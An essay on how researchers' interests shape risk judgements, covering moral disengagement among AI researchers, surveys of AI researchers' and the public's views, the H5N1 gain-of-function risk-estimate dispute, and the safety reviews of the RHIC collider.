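A scientist can see the harm clearly and still feel that it has nothing to do with her. The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people with ordinary moral standards avoid applying them to their own conduct, which he called moral disengagement. In 2026 Max Tegmark and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a psychologist, applied his ideas to AI researchers:

- Moral justification: the work serves a noble purpose, such as helping democracy prevail, and the researcher never checks whether it really does.
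- Euphemistic labelling: bland words hide the harm. Dismissing workers becomes "productivity gains".
- Advantageous comparison: the researcher compares herself only with people who behave worse, such as the staff of a more reckless company.
- Displacement of responsibility: the real decision belongs to managers, investors or history, since the technology is "inevitable".
- Diffusion of responsibility: hundreds of people contribute to the system, so none of them feels answerable for it.
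- Ignoring the consequences: the researcher doesn't look up the lawsuits against her employer, or find out whether it lobbies against laws she supports.
- Dehumanisation: people disappear into categories. A programmer who has lost his job becomes part of "the labour market".
- Blaming others: critics are "doomers" or "Luddites", so nobody has to answer them.

Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark also warn researchers against making exceptions for themselves. A researcher may have strict principles about injustice but set them aside when she judges her own employer, salary or shares.

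Some of what Nathan and Hyams heard fits this list. A computer scientist told them that colleagues know someone will have to build institutions and laws to control what they are making, but think "it's somebody else's job". A biologist who helped set up safety checks among DNA manufacturers recalled having to "stare down" opponents who argued that a company would bear no responsibility if it sold smallpox to a customer who released it.

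Some readers of the 2026 essay objected that its wording already assumes its conclusion. Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark want researchers to stop saying "capabilities research" and to think of themselves as helping to build systems that may displace workers, manipulate users or increase the risk of human extinction. They call AI development a "race to replace". One reader complained that this asks everyone to adopt the authors' view of where the work will lead and treats disagreement as a personal flaw. Another replied that the essay is for people who already share the authors' worries, and that companies choose flattering words too, calling staff "people" when treating them well and "resources" when not.

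The objection is right about the vocabulary. A researcher could just as easily describe the same work as helping to cure diseases, and neither description is neutral. Most of the arguments on Bandura's list are also sometimes correct. Managers are sometimes responsible for a decision. Some projects do serve a noble purpose, and a person who mentions it may have checked. Anyone who treats every defence as a rationalisation will conclude that all researchers are rationalising, whatever they are working on. Bandura's list is more useful as a set of prompts, because a researcher who notices herself using one of these arguments has a reason to check whether it is true.

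People asked to look for disengagement in themselves may also miss it, because the lawsuit experiments showed that people who know about a bias tend to see it in others rather than in themselves. Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark have a more promising suggestion, which is that people write down in advance what would make them resign and show the list to others. Someone else can then point out that a researcher's standards are slipping, even if she hasn't noticed.

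### Are AI researchers more optimistic than the public?

People who work on AI think better of it than people who don't, as we would expect if interests shape judgement. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers around the world in the summer of 2024 and compared their answers with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Both surveys included questions about the balance between AI's benefits and its risks, and about the ways, "if any", AI could have a positive impact on people's lives.

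In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about AI systems that could have experiences such as pleasure and pain (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025).

| Opinion | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks | 87% | 57% (UK) |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% (UK) |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% (UK) |
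| Developers should never build AI with subjective experience | 17% | 41% (US) |
| Governments should regulate such AI now | 41% | 66% (US) |

The first row combines people who think the benefits are greater with people who think the two sides are equal, so it doesn't show that 87% of researchers see a net good. 15% of the public gave neither of the answers in the first two rows, compared with 4% of researchers. Excluding these people changes the first-row figures to about 91% of researchers and 67% of the public, which narrows the gap from 30 points to 24.

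The samples are imperfect too. Fewer than 8% of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues invited completed the survey, and the researchers and the public answered at different times. The researchers came from 92 countries and the public only from Britain, although researchers based there gave broadly similar answers to the rest. Opinions may also have changed since 2024.

The two groups disagreed mainly about what good AI might do, and much less about its harms. Both named disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime as the top three harms. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and others. Of those scientists, 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Only about a fifth of the scientists were straightforwardly positive, compared with 4% of the public.

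Researchers could be more optimistic because they know more. Someone who has watched an AI system help with a medical problem has evidence that most people lack. Selection could also explain the gap, since people who expect AI to do harm are less likely to spend their careers building it. Or the researchers' interests could have affected their judgement, which would be consistent with the experiments. A single survey cannot separate these explanations, and all of them may be partly true.

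Other kinds of evidence could show how much selection, knowledge and interest each contribute to the gap between AI researchers' optimism and the public's. Surveying students before they choose a field, and again ten years later, would show whether the optimists were optimistic from the start. If they were, selection explains much of the gap. One could test the effect of knowledge by teaching a random group of citizens about AI for several months and seeing whether they moved towards the researchers' view, provided that the teachers had no stake of their own. One could test the effect of interest by comparing people who know equally much but have different amounts to lose, such as researchers who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly missed one. Nobody can assign scientists to laboratories at random, as Spamann did with his lawyers, but comparing narrow winners with narrow losers comes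 fairly close.

Existing surveys provide some weak evidence. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Their interests could explain this, but optimists may also be more inclined to join companies. The two groups hardly differed on a question that directly affects companies' costs, with 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers saying that AI companies should need explicit permission from creators before training on their text or images.

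Dreksler and colleagues found that AI researchers and the US public made almost the same forecasts, typically giving a 50% chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2050. The two groups disagreed much more about whether anyone should restrict work on such systems. Because their forecasts were so similar, researchers' knowing more about how fast AI is advancing can't explain that disagreement. It is consistent with people resisting limits on their own field, but researchers were also less likely to think such systems especially dangerous, and they may know more about how rules go wrong.

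Researchers do sometimes favour what is inconvenient for them. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) report a 2019 survey of 524 machine learning researchers. In the survey, 59% wanted work that might do harm to be reviewed before publication, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, although giving these answers required no sacrifice.

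### How much distrust is justified?

Researchers' motives matter for the parts of a judgement that outsiders have to take on trust, such as how carefully a team will work or which unpublished failures it regards as important. Having an interest in the outcome doesn't make a researcher's claim false. The physicists who calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere wanted to build one, but another physicist could check their calculation without knowing that.

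How much to distrust an expert who has an interest in a project depends on what the expert says. Suppose outsiders think a project is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A disinterested expert would call 95% of safe projects safe, but also 20% of dangerous ones. An expert who wants the project to go ahead would call 98% of safe projects safe, but also 70% of dangerous ones. If the disinterested expert says the project is safe, the probability that it is safe rises from 50% to 83%. If the interested expert says so, it rises only to 58%. But if either expert says the project is dangerous, the probability that it is dangerous rises to about 94%.

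With these invented numbers, outsiders should give little weight to the interested expert's reassurance but almost full weight to her warning. This works only if they know which way her interest biases her, and people disagree about that for AI companies.

Researchers often reply that they would share the losses. A microbiologist told Nathan and Hyams that researchers are sensitive to everyone's concerns because "we're all part of the human population" that an escaped pathogen would affect. Another interviewee said that selling the DNA for a deadly virus would ruin the company responsible. Shared losses do give people a reason to judge accurately, but in the experiments, people offered money or marks for accuracy still misjudged in favour of their own side.

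Critics have interests too. Tegmark has warned publicly about AI for years and would lose some of his reputation if it turned out to be harmless. Campaigners need donations, and journalists need readers. Their interests deserve the same scrutiny as anyone else's, which includes asking what they lost or risked by making a claim. Daniel Kokotajlo put almost $2 million of shares at risk when he left OpenAI without signing a promise not to disparage it, according to Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark. That makes greed an unlikely explanation for his criticisms, though it doesn't prove them right.

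This reasoning is easier to apply to other people than to oneself. Nathan and Hyams noticed that their interviewees often described colleagues as indifferent to the dangers of their work and presented themselves as exceptions. They may have been exceptions, since people who care about a subject are more likely to agree to an interview about it, but their colleagues might also have described them as indifferent.

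## Why a risk estimate is not neutral: the bird flu experiments

If a government asked scientists with no stake in a project how dangerous it was, their answer could still depend on their values. Evidence about a risk is never complete, so someone has to decide how much is enough.

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave this argument its classic form in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job, but no hypothesis is ever completely verified. Before accepting one, a scientist has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk.

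Under the break-even formula, the acceptable risk depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If wrongly calling the drug safe is 99 times as bad as wrongly calling it poisonous, nobody should call it safe unless the chance of poison is below 1%. If shipping bad buckles is only twice as bad as scrapping good ones, they can be shipped when the chance of defects is below one in three. Two inspectors with identical test results could reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about how much worse one mistake is than the other, and neither would have made a scientific error.

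Rudner thought it would be instructive to know how high a probability the atomic bomb's designers required before accepting that no uncontrollable chain reaction would occur. Compton's limit of three in a million, if he ever set it, would be one answer.

### Could scientists just report the probability?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that a scientist's task is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept them. Other people can then decide what to do. This view is appealing because different people use the same estimate for different purposes. A town that wants to build a hospital below a steep slope needs a much lower chance of a landslide than a farmer who wants to graze sheep there. A geologist who said only that the slope was "safe" would be deciding for both of them how much risk to accept.

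Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that stating a probability of 2% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, which again requires enough evidence. This answer isn't very convincing, because a person can be 70% confident that it will rain without first accepting a separate hypothesis about her confidence. Philosophers still disagree about whether anyone has refuted Jeffrey.

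Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives critics of Jeffrey a stronger argument by looking at what scientists do before they have a probability to report. Using studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, she argues that scientists risk error when they choose a method, characterise their data and interpret their results. Someone examining tissue from exposed animals, for instance, may have to decide whether a doubtful slide shows a tumour. Counting every doubtful slide as a tumour makes the chemical look more dangerous than counting none. A regulator who receives only the final percentage cannot undo those choices.

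A defender of Jeffrey could ask the scientists to publish the result both ways. That works well when a few slides are doubtful, but less well when an estimate depends on a long series of quantities that nobody has measured, as the bird flu estimates did.

### The ferret experiments

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from person to person. In 2011, two teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for people. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the teams hoped to find signs that would help health officials spot a dangerous strain in nature.

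Fouchier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make" (Selgelid, 2016, *Gain-of-Function Research*). The US government's biosecurity advisory board at first wanted the two papers published without their methods, then approved publishing revised versions in full, and both appeared in 2012. Supporters expected the research to improve surveillance and vaccines. Critics doubted those benefits and worried that someone would use the papers to make a weapon, or that the virus would escape by accident.

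The risk of an accident is easier to estimate than the risk of sabotage because laboratories keep some records of accidents. In December 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Tom Inglesby published a rough estimate of the accident risk, and in January 2015 Fouchier published his own.

### Two chains of multiplication

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied four quantities:

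- The chance that a worker catches the virus. American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had reported 4 infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year for each laboratory.
- The chance that the infection then spreads around the world, which they put at 5% to 60%.
- The share of the world's 7 billion people who would catch it. In past flu pandemics this was 24% to 38%.
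- The share of infected people who would die, from 1% for a much weakened virus to 60% for one as deadly as H5N1 seemed to be.

The first two give a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic for each laboratory-year. Including the other two gives an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. (The paper says that the mildest pandemic would kill 2 million people, which must be a slip. Its own inputs give about 17 million, and that is the figure that leads to 2,000.)

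Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same accident reports but objected that they described ordinary laboratories. His staff worked with the virus only inside sealed cabinets, had been vaccinated against it, and would take antiviral drugs and go into quarantine after any suspected exposure. He lowered his risk estimate for each precaution and concluded that an infection would spread beyond his laboratory less than once in 33 billion years.

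His estimate of the chance, per laboratory-year, of an infection that spreads is about 40 million times lower than theirs. The table shows what makes up the difference.

| Fouchier's adjustment | Reduces the risk by a factor of | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counting people with access instead of laboratories | 3.4 | Accident reports; his laboratory had 10 people |
| Counting only infections with viruses | 4 | None of the reported infections involved a virus |
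| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccinating staff | 2.9 | Studies of ordinary flu vaccines |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | Studies of flu patients |
| Treated staff giving off less virus | 100 | Assumption, citing earlier studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | Staff meet one person at most, instead of about 100 |
| Virus spreading less well in people than pandemic flu | 2 | Assumption, based partly on ferrets |

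The three round numbers, 10, 100 and 100, together lower Fouchier's estimate by a factor of 100,000. The other five adjustments lower it by a factor of about 400. The two sides also disagreed about how deadly the virus would be, but even lowering the death rate from 60% to 1% reduces the expected deaths only by a factor of 60.

### What to do with an unknown number

Fouchier acknowledged that nobody knew exactly how much his cabinets and training reduced the risk. He assumed a factor of at least 10 and called his estimates conservative. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factor of 10 arbitrary. They wrote that filling a gap in the data with a large number was inconsistent with the caution such dangerous work requires. They agreed that the precautions should count for something, but left impartial assessors to decide how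 much.

This is inductive risk in practice. When nobody has measured how well a precaution works, an assessor can give it credit until someone shows that it fails, or give it little credit until someone shows that it works. The choice depends partly on which is worse, stopping useful research needlessly or allowing a pandemic. Reporting a probability, as Jeffrey advised, doesn't avoid that choice, because the assessor has to make it to estimate the probability.

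Some of the dispute was about calculation rather than values. Fouchier made two mistakes. He left out infections with bacteria but kept the laboratories that worked on bacteria in his total, which makes work with viruses look safer than it is. He also treated zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years as showing a rate below 1 in 2,044, although the usual statistical upper limit is about three times higher. Lipsitch and Inglesby counted infections at biosafety level 3 but had to divide them by laboratory-years at levels 2, 3 and 4, which makes their infection rate too low, as they pointed out.

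They also challenged the two factors of 100. Clinical studies suggested that vaccination and drugs together would make an infected worker perhaps 5 to 8 times less infectious. Quarantine helps only if somebody notices the exposure, and in most laboratory infections investigators had been unable to identify a direct cause. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, quarantine lowers the average risk by a factor of only about 9, even if it works in the other nine as well as Fouchier assumed.

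Fouchier's calculation also assumes that an accident would happen to his own vaccinated staff. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, workers sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they wrongly thought it was harmless or did not know it was contaminated. None of Fouchier's precautions would protect an unvaccinated person who opened such a package in another building.

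Lipsitch and Inglesby added that Ord's worry about tiny calculated probabilities applies to Fouchier's figure of 1 in 33 billion. If there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that his reasoning contains a serious error, and the true risk in that case is Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, 1 in 10,000, then the overall risk is about 1 in 10 million. That is more than 3,000 times higher than Fouchier's estimate. He would need to be almost perfectly certain of his method to defend his number.

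Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American campaign group, accepted Fouchier's infection rate of one in a million per laboratory-year for the sake of argument in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time* (2015). But Klotz assumed that 10% of infections would start a pandemic and that a pandemic would kill 140 million people. The result was still 14 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

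In his *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, Fouchier (2015) objected that Klotz had given no reason for the 10%. He also said that only a handful of laboratories did such work, not the 30 Klotz had supposed, though this affects only the total and not the 14 deaths for each laboratory. Fouchier conceded three of Lipsitch and Inglesby's points: the factor of 10 needed more analysis, vaccines were not readily available for some bird flu viruses, and safety measures could not prevent a deliberate theft. He didn't publish a new estimate in that letter.

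### Did the virus threaten people at all?

Fouchier also argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in humans. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that the case for the experiments had depended on ferrets being a good guide to humans. If ferrets are a poor guide, the virus is less dangerous, but the list of warning signs is also less useful.

They illustrated this by supposing that only a quarter of such viruses are dangerous to people. The expected deaths would fall to a quarter of the original estimate but remain very large. Health officials relying on the same warning signs, however, would be responding to a weakened virus three times out of four. Fouchier answered that scientists can still learn how viruses spread from an imperfect animal model, as they have learned about immunity from mice. This is a fair defence of the experiments as basic science, but it means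 giving up the claim to some of the more immediate benefits that would have justified the risk.

Neither side's estimate put a number on the benefits. Fouchier observed that natural flu pandemics occur about every 30 years, and that the next one is therefore far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. A pandemic every 30 years is a yearly chance of about 3.3%, which is far higher than even his critics' figures for a single laboratory. But that doesn't show the extra risk is worth taking. If a laboratory adds a 0.1% yearly chance of an equally deadly pandemic, its work has to reduce the expected toll of natural ones by about 3% to offset that risk. If it adds 0.01%, a reduction of 0.3% is enough, and on Fouchier's estimate almost any benefit would be enough.

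CDC scientists wrote that they had sent teams to Cambodia after finding mutations there that the ferret experiments had identified. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that nobody knew whether those strains were more dangerous than average, and that they had seen no effect of the experiments on countries' preparations for H5N1. They also thought the experiments should be compared with what the same money could achieve elsewhere, such as in surveillance or vaccine research.

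### What each author stood to gain

At the end of his first letter, Fouchier declared that he worked on these experiments, that the European Union and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for them, and that he was an inventor on a patent related to flu genetics. If his critics won, he stood to lose funding and a line of research that had made him well known.

Lipsitch and Inglesby had no such experiments to lose, but they had publicly called for a moratorium, and a finding that the risk was negligible would have embarrassed them. Inglesby also ran a centre for health security, and such centres may attract more support when people are worried about pandemics. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* records that NIH had paid for both ferret studies. But NIH also funded Lipsitch, so he was criticising one of his own funders.

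Almost all of Fouchier's adjustments lowered the estimated risk. One would expect this if his interests had affected his judgement, but also if his laboratory really was safer than most. He knew the laboratory much better than his critics did. Lipsitch and Inglesby at least listed five reasons why their own figures might be too high and three why they might be too low.

### From a voluntary pause to a funding ban

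In January 2012 the lead researchers and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. This was self-regulation, meaning a scientific community set and enforced its own rules. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, they extended the pause, then ended it after a year because they had decided that some countries met the conditions for resuming. The pause allowed time for public debate, but the people who wanted to do the experiments decided when it ended.

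In October 2014, after mishaps with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in its own laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them. The pause affected 18 of more than 250 NIH projects on these viruses, by Lipsitch and Inglesby's count. NIH then hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits.

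The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a framework for reviewing such experiments before funding them, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts. The advisory board had recommended this. Just over a year later, news emerged that the department had approved new experiments without telling the public or describing how it had decided, according to *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the reviewers had treated unknown numbers as Fouchier did or as his critics did.

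The government issued broader rules in 2024, but President Trump ordered their replacement in May 2025. His executive order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and in others without adequate oversight. Renz (2026) explains in *Gain-of-Function Is Back* that the order also suspended federally funded work of this kind within the United States until officials had written a new policy. They had 120 days, but the policy did not appear until July 2026.

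The new policy prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving certain outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, if the consequences for society could be serious. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed such work, reads the policy as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Borderline projects can still receive funding after a risk-benefit analysis and review by an independent body outside the funding agency, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Agencies had up to 120 days, until November 2026, to issue detailed guidance.

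A ban by category avoids the need to estimate expected deaths for every experiment. But somebody still has to decide when a risk is "substantial", and a reviewer who worries more about pandemics than about lost research will presumably apply that word to smaller risks. Wain-Hobson also notes that the policy makes the lead researcher responsible, so the first person to judge whether a project is too dangerous will often be the one who wants to do it.

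### How much the outside assessment settled

Lipsitch and Inglesby had asked for an assessment by people without a clear personal stake. Gryphon did not do the experiments, and in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (2017), two of its staff, Ritterson and Casagrande, describe their task as an independent investigation. But Gryphon was working for NIH, which had funded the disputed research. Selgelid, whose ethical analysis NIH also commissioned, reports a wider complaint that a small group of scientists and people with possible conflicts of interest had dominated the debate.

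Klotz's objection was more practical. In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (2017), he wrote that the comment period was so short that following the whole assessment in detail was nearly impossible, so he examined only the chapter on accidents. These complaints don't show that Gryphon's numbers were wrong, but a rushed consultation makes errors harder to find.

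Gryphon estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance that an accident in such research in the United States would cause a global pandemic, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. Klotz counted 15 laboratories covered by the NIH pause. For 15 laboratories, Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate would give a yearly chance of 0.15% to 1.5%, just above Gryphon's range. Fouchier's rate, which he claimed only for laboratories as careful as his, would give a chance of less than one in two billion, and Gryphon's lowest estimate is about 40,000 times higher.

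The comparison looks different for the bird flu experiments alone. Using mostly Gryphon's numbers, Klotz calculated a chance of 1.8 in 100,000 that an infected worker would start a pandemic if ten laboratories did this work for ten years, or about one in 5.6 million per laboratory-year. That is at least 500 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate and at least 6,000 times higher than Fouchier's. Gryphon's numbers support neither estimate, although they suggest that Fouchier's was further off.

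The assessment therefore replaced a 40-million-fold disagreement with a 50-fold range for the research as a whole. That is progress, but it did not produce agreement about what to do. The government had the assessment both when it resumed funding in 2017 and when it banned funding in 2026. A pandemic and two changes of president came in between, and any of these could have changed how much risk officials would accept without changing anyone's estimate of how often laboratory workers make mistakes.

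An outside assessor would also need data that nobody has collected. Lipsitch and Inglesby asked the CDC to publish accident data by laboratory safety level, and Ritterson and Casagrande called for more basic research on biosafety after finishing their assessment. Measuring how often trained staff fail to notice an exposure would test the assumption behind one of Fouchier's factors of 100, and scientists on either side of the argument could help design the study.

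## Whether anyone can weigh without a stake

Gryphon Scientific had no bird flu experiments of its own to protect, but its client had funded such experiments. People who understand a dangerous project usually have some connection with it, so a completely independent assessor can be hard to find. Philosophers have tried to describe disinterested judgement, and lawyers disagree about how much is worth giving up to get it.

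### The disinterested judge in theory

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith argued that people judge their own conduct by imagining how it would look to an impartial spectator, someone who understands the situation but has no part in it. He described a European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. The man is sorry and then sleeps soundly, although he would lie awake if he expected to lose his little finger the next day. Yet the idea of letting a hundred million strangers die to save the finger would horrify him. Smith attributed this horror to the man's ability to see himself as the spectator would, as one person among many.

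To use this method, a researcher has to set aside her own hopes when they are strongest. Smith doubted that people often manage this, because eagerness usually keeps someone about to act from seeing the matter as an indifferent person would. Spamann's experiment supports him, since asking law students for a neutral observer's view had no detectable effect on their bias.

The American philosopher Roderick Firth wanted a standard that did not depend on anyone's imagination. In a 1952 paper, *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, he proposed that to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would approve of it. His observer has six qualities:

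- Omniscient: it knows every fact that is not itself a moral one, such as whether an altered virus would spread between people.
- Omnipercipient: it can vividly imagine everything at once, including what each possible victim and each possible patient would feel.
- Disinterested: it has no interest in any particular person or thing, so it would not favour its own child or its own laboratory.
- Dispassionate: it feels no emotion, such as envy, towards anyone in particular.
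- Consistent: it reacts in the same way to the same kind of case.
- Normal: in other respects it resembles an ordinary human being.

Roderick Firth's ideal observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine them all, and has no stake in the outcome. Nobody knows or can imagine that much. Firth was defining moral words, but his list is also useful for choosing a committee. An assessor chosen for having no interest in the project may know less about it and be worse at imagining how it could fail.

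In 1942, the sociologist Robert Merton named disinterestedness as one of four norms of science, along with sharing results, judging claims without regard to who makes them, and organised scepticism. He did not expect individual scientists to be disinterested, and he saw no good evidence that they were unusually honest. He thought fraud was rare in science because of its institutions. Scientists publish their work, and rivals who can check it win credit by finding mistakes, so even a vain or greedy scientist usually does best by telling the truth.

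Under Merton's system, a judge can have selfish motives as long as her competitors have the data and enough time to check it. A secret project has no such competitors. A project that could end in an irreversible disaster may not leave critics enough time, because they have to finish before the experiment starts.

### The rule against judging one's own case

Lawyers have a rule, dating back to Roman law, that nobody should be the judge in their own case. The rule needs five premises to justify taking the decision about a risky project away from its researchers.

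1. The researchers have an interest in the verdict.
2. That interest makes a wrong verdict more likely.
3. The people who rely on the verdict cannot easily correct the error.
4. Someone without the interest is available to judge.
5. That person would judge at least as well overall.

Good evidence supports the first three premises. The experiments on lawyers and auditors support the second, for example, and the trouble with disclosure supports the third. But all three could be true while the last two were false. The rule can also be defended on grounds other than accuracy, because people can reasonably reject a verdict that their opponent reached alone, even if it is correct. That defence concerns the right to decide rather than competence, which is the subject of the five premises.

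In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, the American legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2012) calls the rule "a misleading half-truth". He accepts that lawmakers should sometimes design institutions to be impartial, but points out that public law often lets officials and institutions judge the extent of their own powers. Sometimes there is no alternative, because the fourth premise is false. If a lawsuit concerns the pay of every federal judge, every federal judge has an interest in it. American courts deal with such cases by the rule of necessity, which Bayer (2007), in *The Rule of Necessity*, sums up in a court's words: "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified."

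An experiment that could destroy the Earth does not create the same problem, because a danger that everyone shares gives nobody a special reason to say yes. Only a few people would also gain a prize or a career from the experiment, so a laboratory can look for assessors among the rest.

Vermeule's other criticism is that using an impartial judge, even when one is available, can mean giving up too much expertise, independence and what he calls institutional "energy". People with a stake in a matter tend to know more about it and have a reason to work hard on it, while someone with nothing to gain may not read all the material.

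Suppose a safety argument contains a serious flaw. An insider notices it 80% of the time but plays it down in a quarter of those cases, so she reports it 60% of the time. An outsider reports every flaw he notices but notices this one only 40% of the time. Replacing the insider with the outsider makes the review worse, though it would make the review better if he noticed the flaw 70% of the time. With the original numbers, having both of them review the argument catches the flaw 76% of the time, assuming they overlook things independently. Vermeule's point is therefore a good reason to include insiders in a review, but a weaker reason to exclude outsiders.

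### Physicists review their own colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Some people worried that it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek tried to calm these fears, but he also said the machine might produce strangelets, which he called a "speculative but quite respectable possibility". He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but *The Black Hole Case* (2009) credits his remark with starting the controversy.

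Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark. Strange matter would also contain a third, and some physicists have suggested it could be more stable than ordinary matter. A strangelet is a small clump of strange matter. If a negatively charged strangelet survived long enough, it would attract nearby nuclei, convert them into more strange matter and keep growing until it had consumed the planet. This episode supports Vermeule, because it took a specialist to think of the danger that the safety reviews then treated most seriously.

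The members of Brookhaven's review panel were Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek himself. Busza also led one of the experiments that would use the machine. The physicists Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz wrote a second assessment for CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which was planning similar collisions.

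In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the Brookhaven panel concluded that well-established physics firmly excluded a catastrophe and that there was no reason to delay the collider. It used theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets and evidence from cosmic rays. Fast nuclei from space have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years, and if such collisions could start a runaway reaction, the Moon should have disappeared long ago.

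The comparison with the Moon isn't exact. A strangelet made there would be moving fast and might pass through without reacting, while a collider could produce a slow one. The CERN panel therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Some of the strangelets would slow down, end up inside new stars and destroy them, so the number of exploding stars astronomers observe limits how often this can happen. The Moon argument also assumed that collisions between iron nuclei, which are common in cosmic rays, are a good guide to collisions between gold nuclei. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that gold nuclei are more than three times as heavy.

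In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, the CERN panel admitted that someone could always invent a special hypothesis to defeat the argument, but judged RHIC safe "beyond reasonable doubt".

### What Adrian Kent objected to

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, did not dispute that the experiments were probably safe. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he asked whether the risk limits that the panels had calculated from cosmic rays were low enough to be reassuring on their own. He multiplied each limit by the world's population, then about 6 billion. The table uses the Brookhaven panel's revised figures for ten years of experiments.

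| Calculation | Highest chance of disaster | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Brookhaven, middle assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Brookhaven, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| CERN, slow destruction of the Earth | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| CERN, main result | 1 in 50 million | 120 |

These are upper limits, not estimates, and Kent stressed that the real risk might be exactly zero. But he thought the authorities would never have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so they should not accept a limit that allows for an average of 120 deaths unless other arguments show that the real risk is lower. De Rújula responded, according to *New Scientist*, that multiplying the limit by the population was "absurd".

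Some of the panels' reassurances were wrong. The first version of the Brookhaven review said that an upper limit on the risk of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The CERN panel wrote that its main result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the risk equalled the panel's own limit, the Earth would have a 63% chance of being destroyed in that time.

After Kent complained, the Brookhaven panel withdrew its remarks about safety margins, improved its limits tenfold and said it was not trying to decide how much risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the American government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the panel's first version. He knew of no attempt to seek approval again, and Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

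Kent also suggested how low a limit should be. British rules on nuclear waste rejected any yearly risk above one in a million of an accident that might kill about five people. Applying the same standard to a disaster that would kill everyone gives a yearly limit of about 1 in 10^15, or one expected death every 170,000 years. He calculated that the limit falls to 1 in 10^22 if future generations count too.

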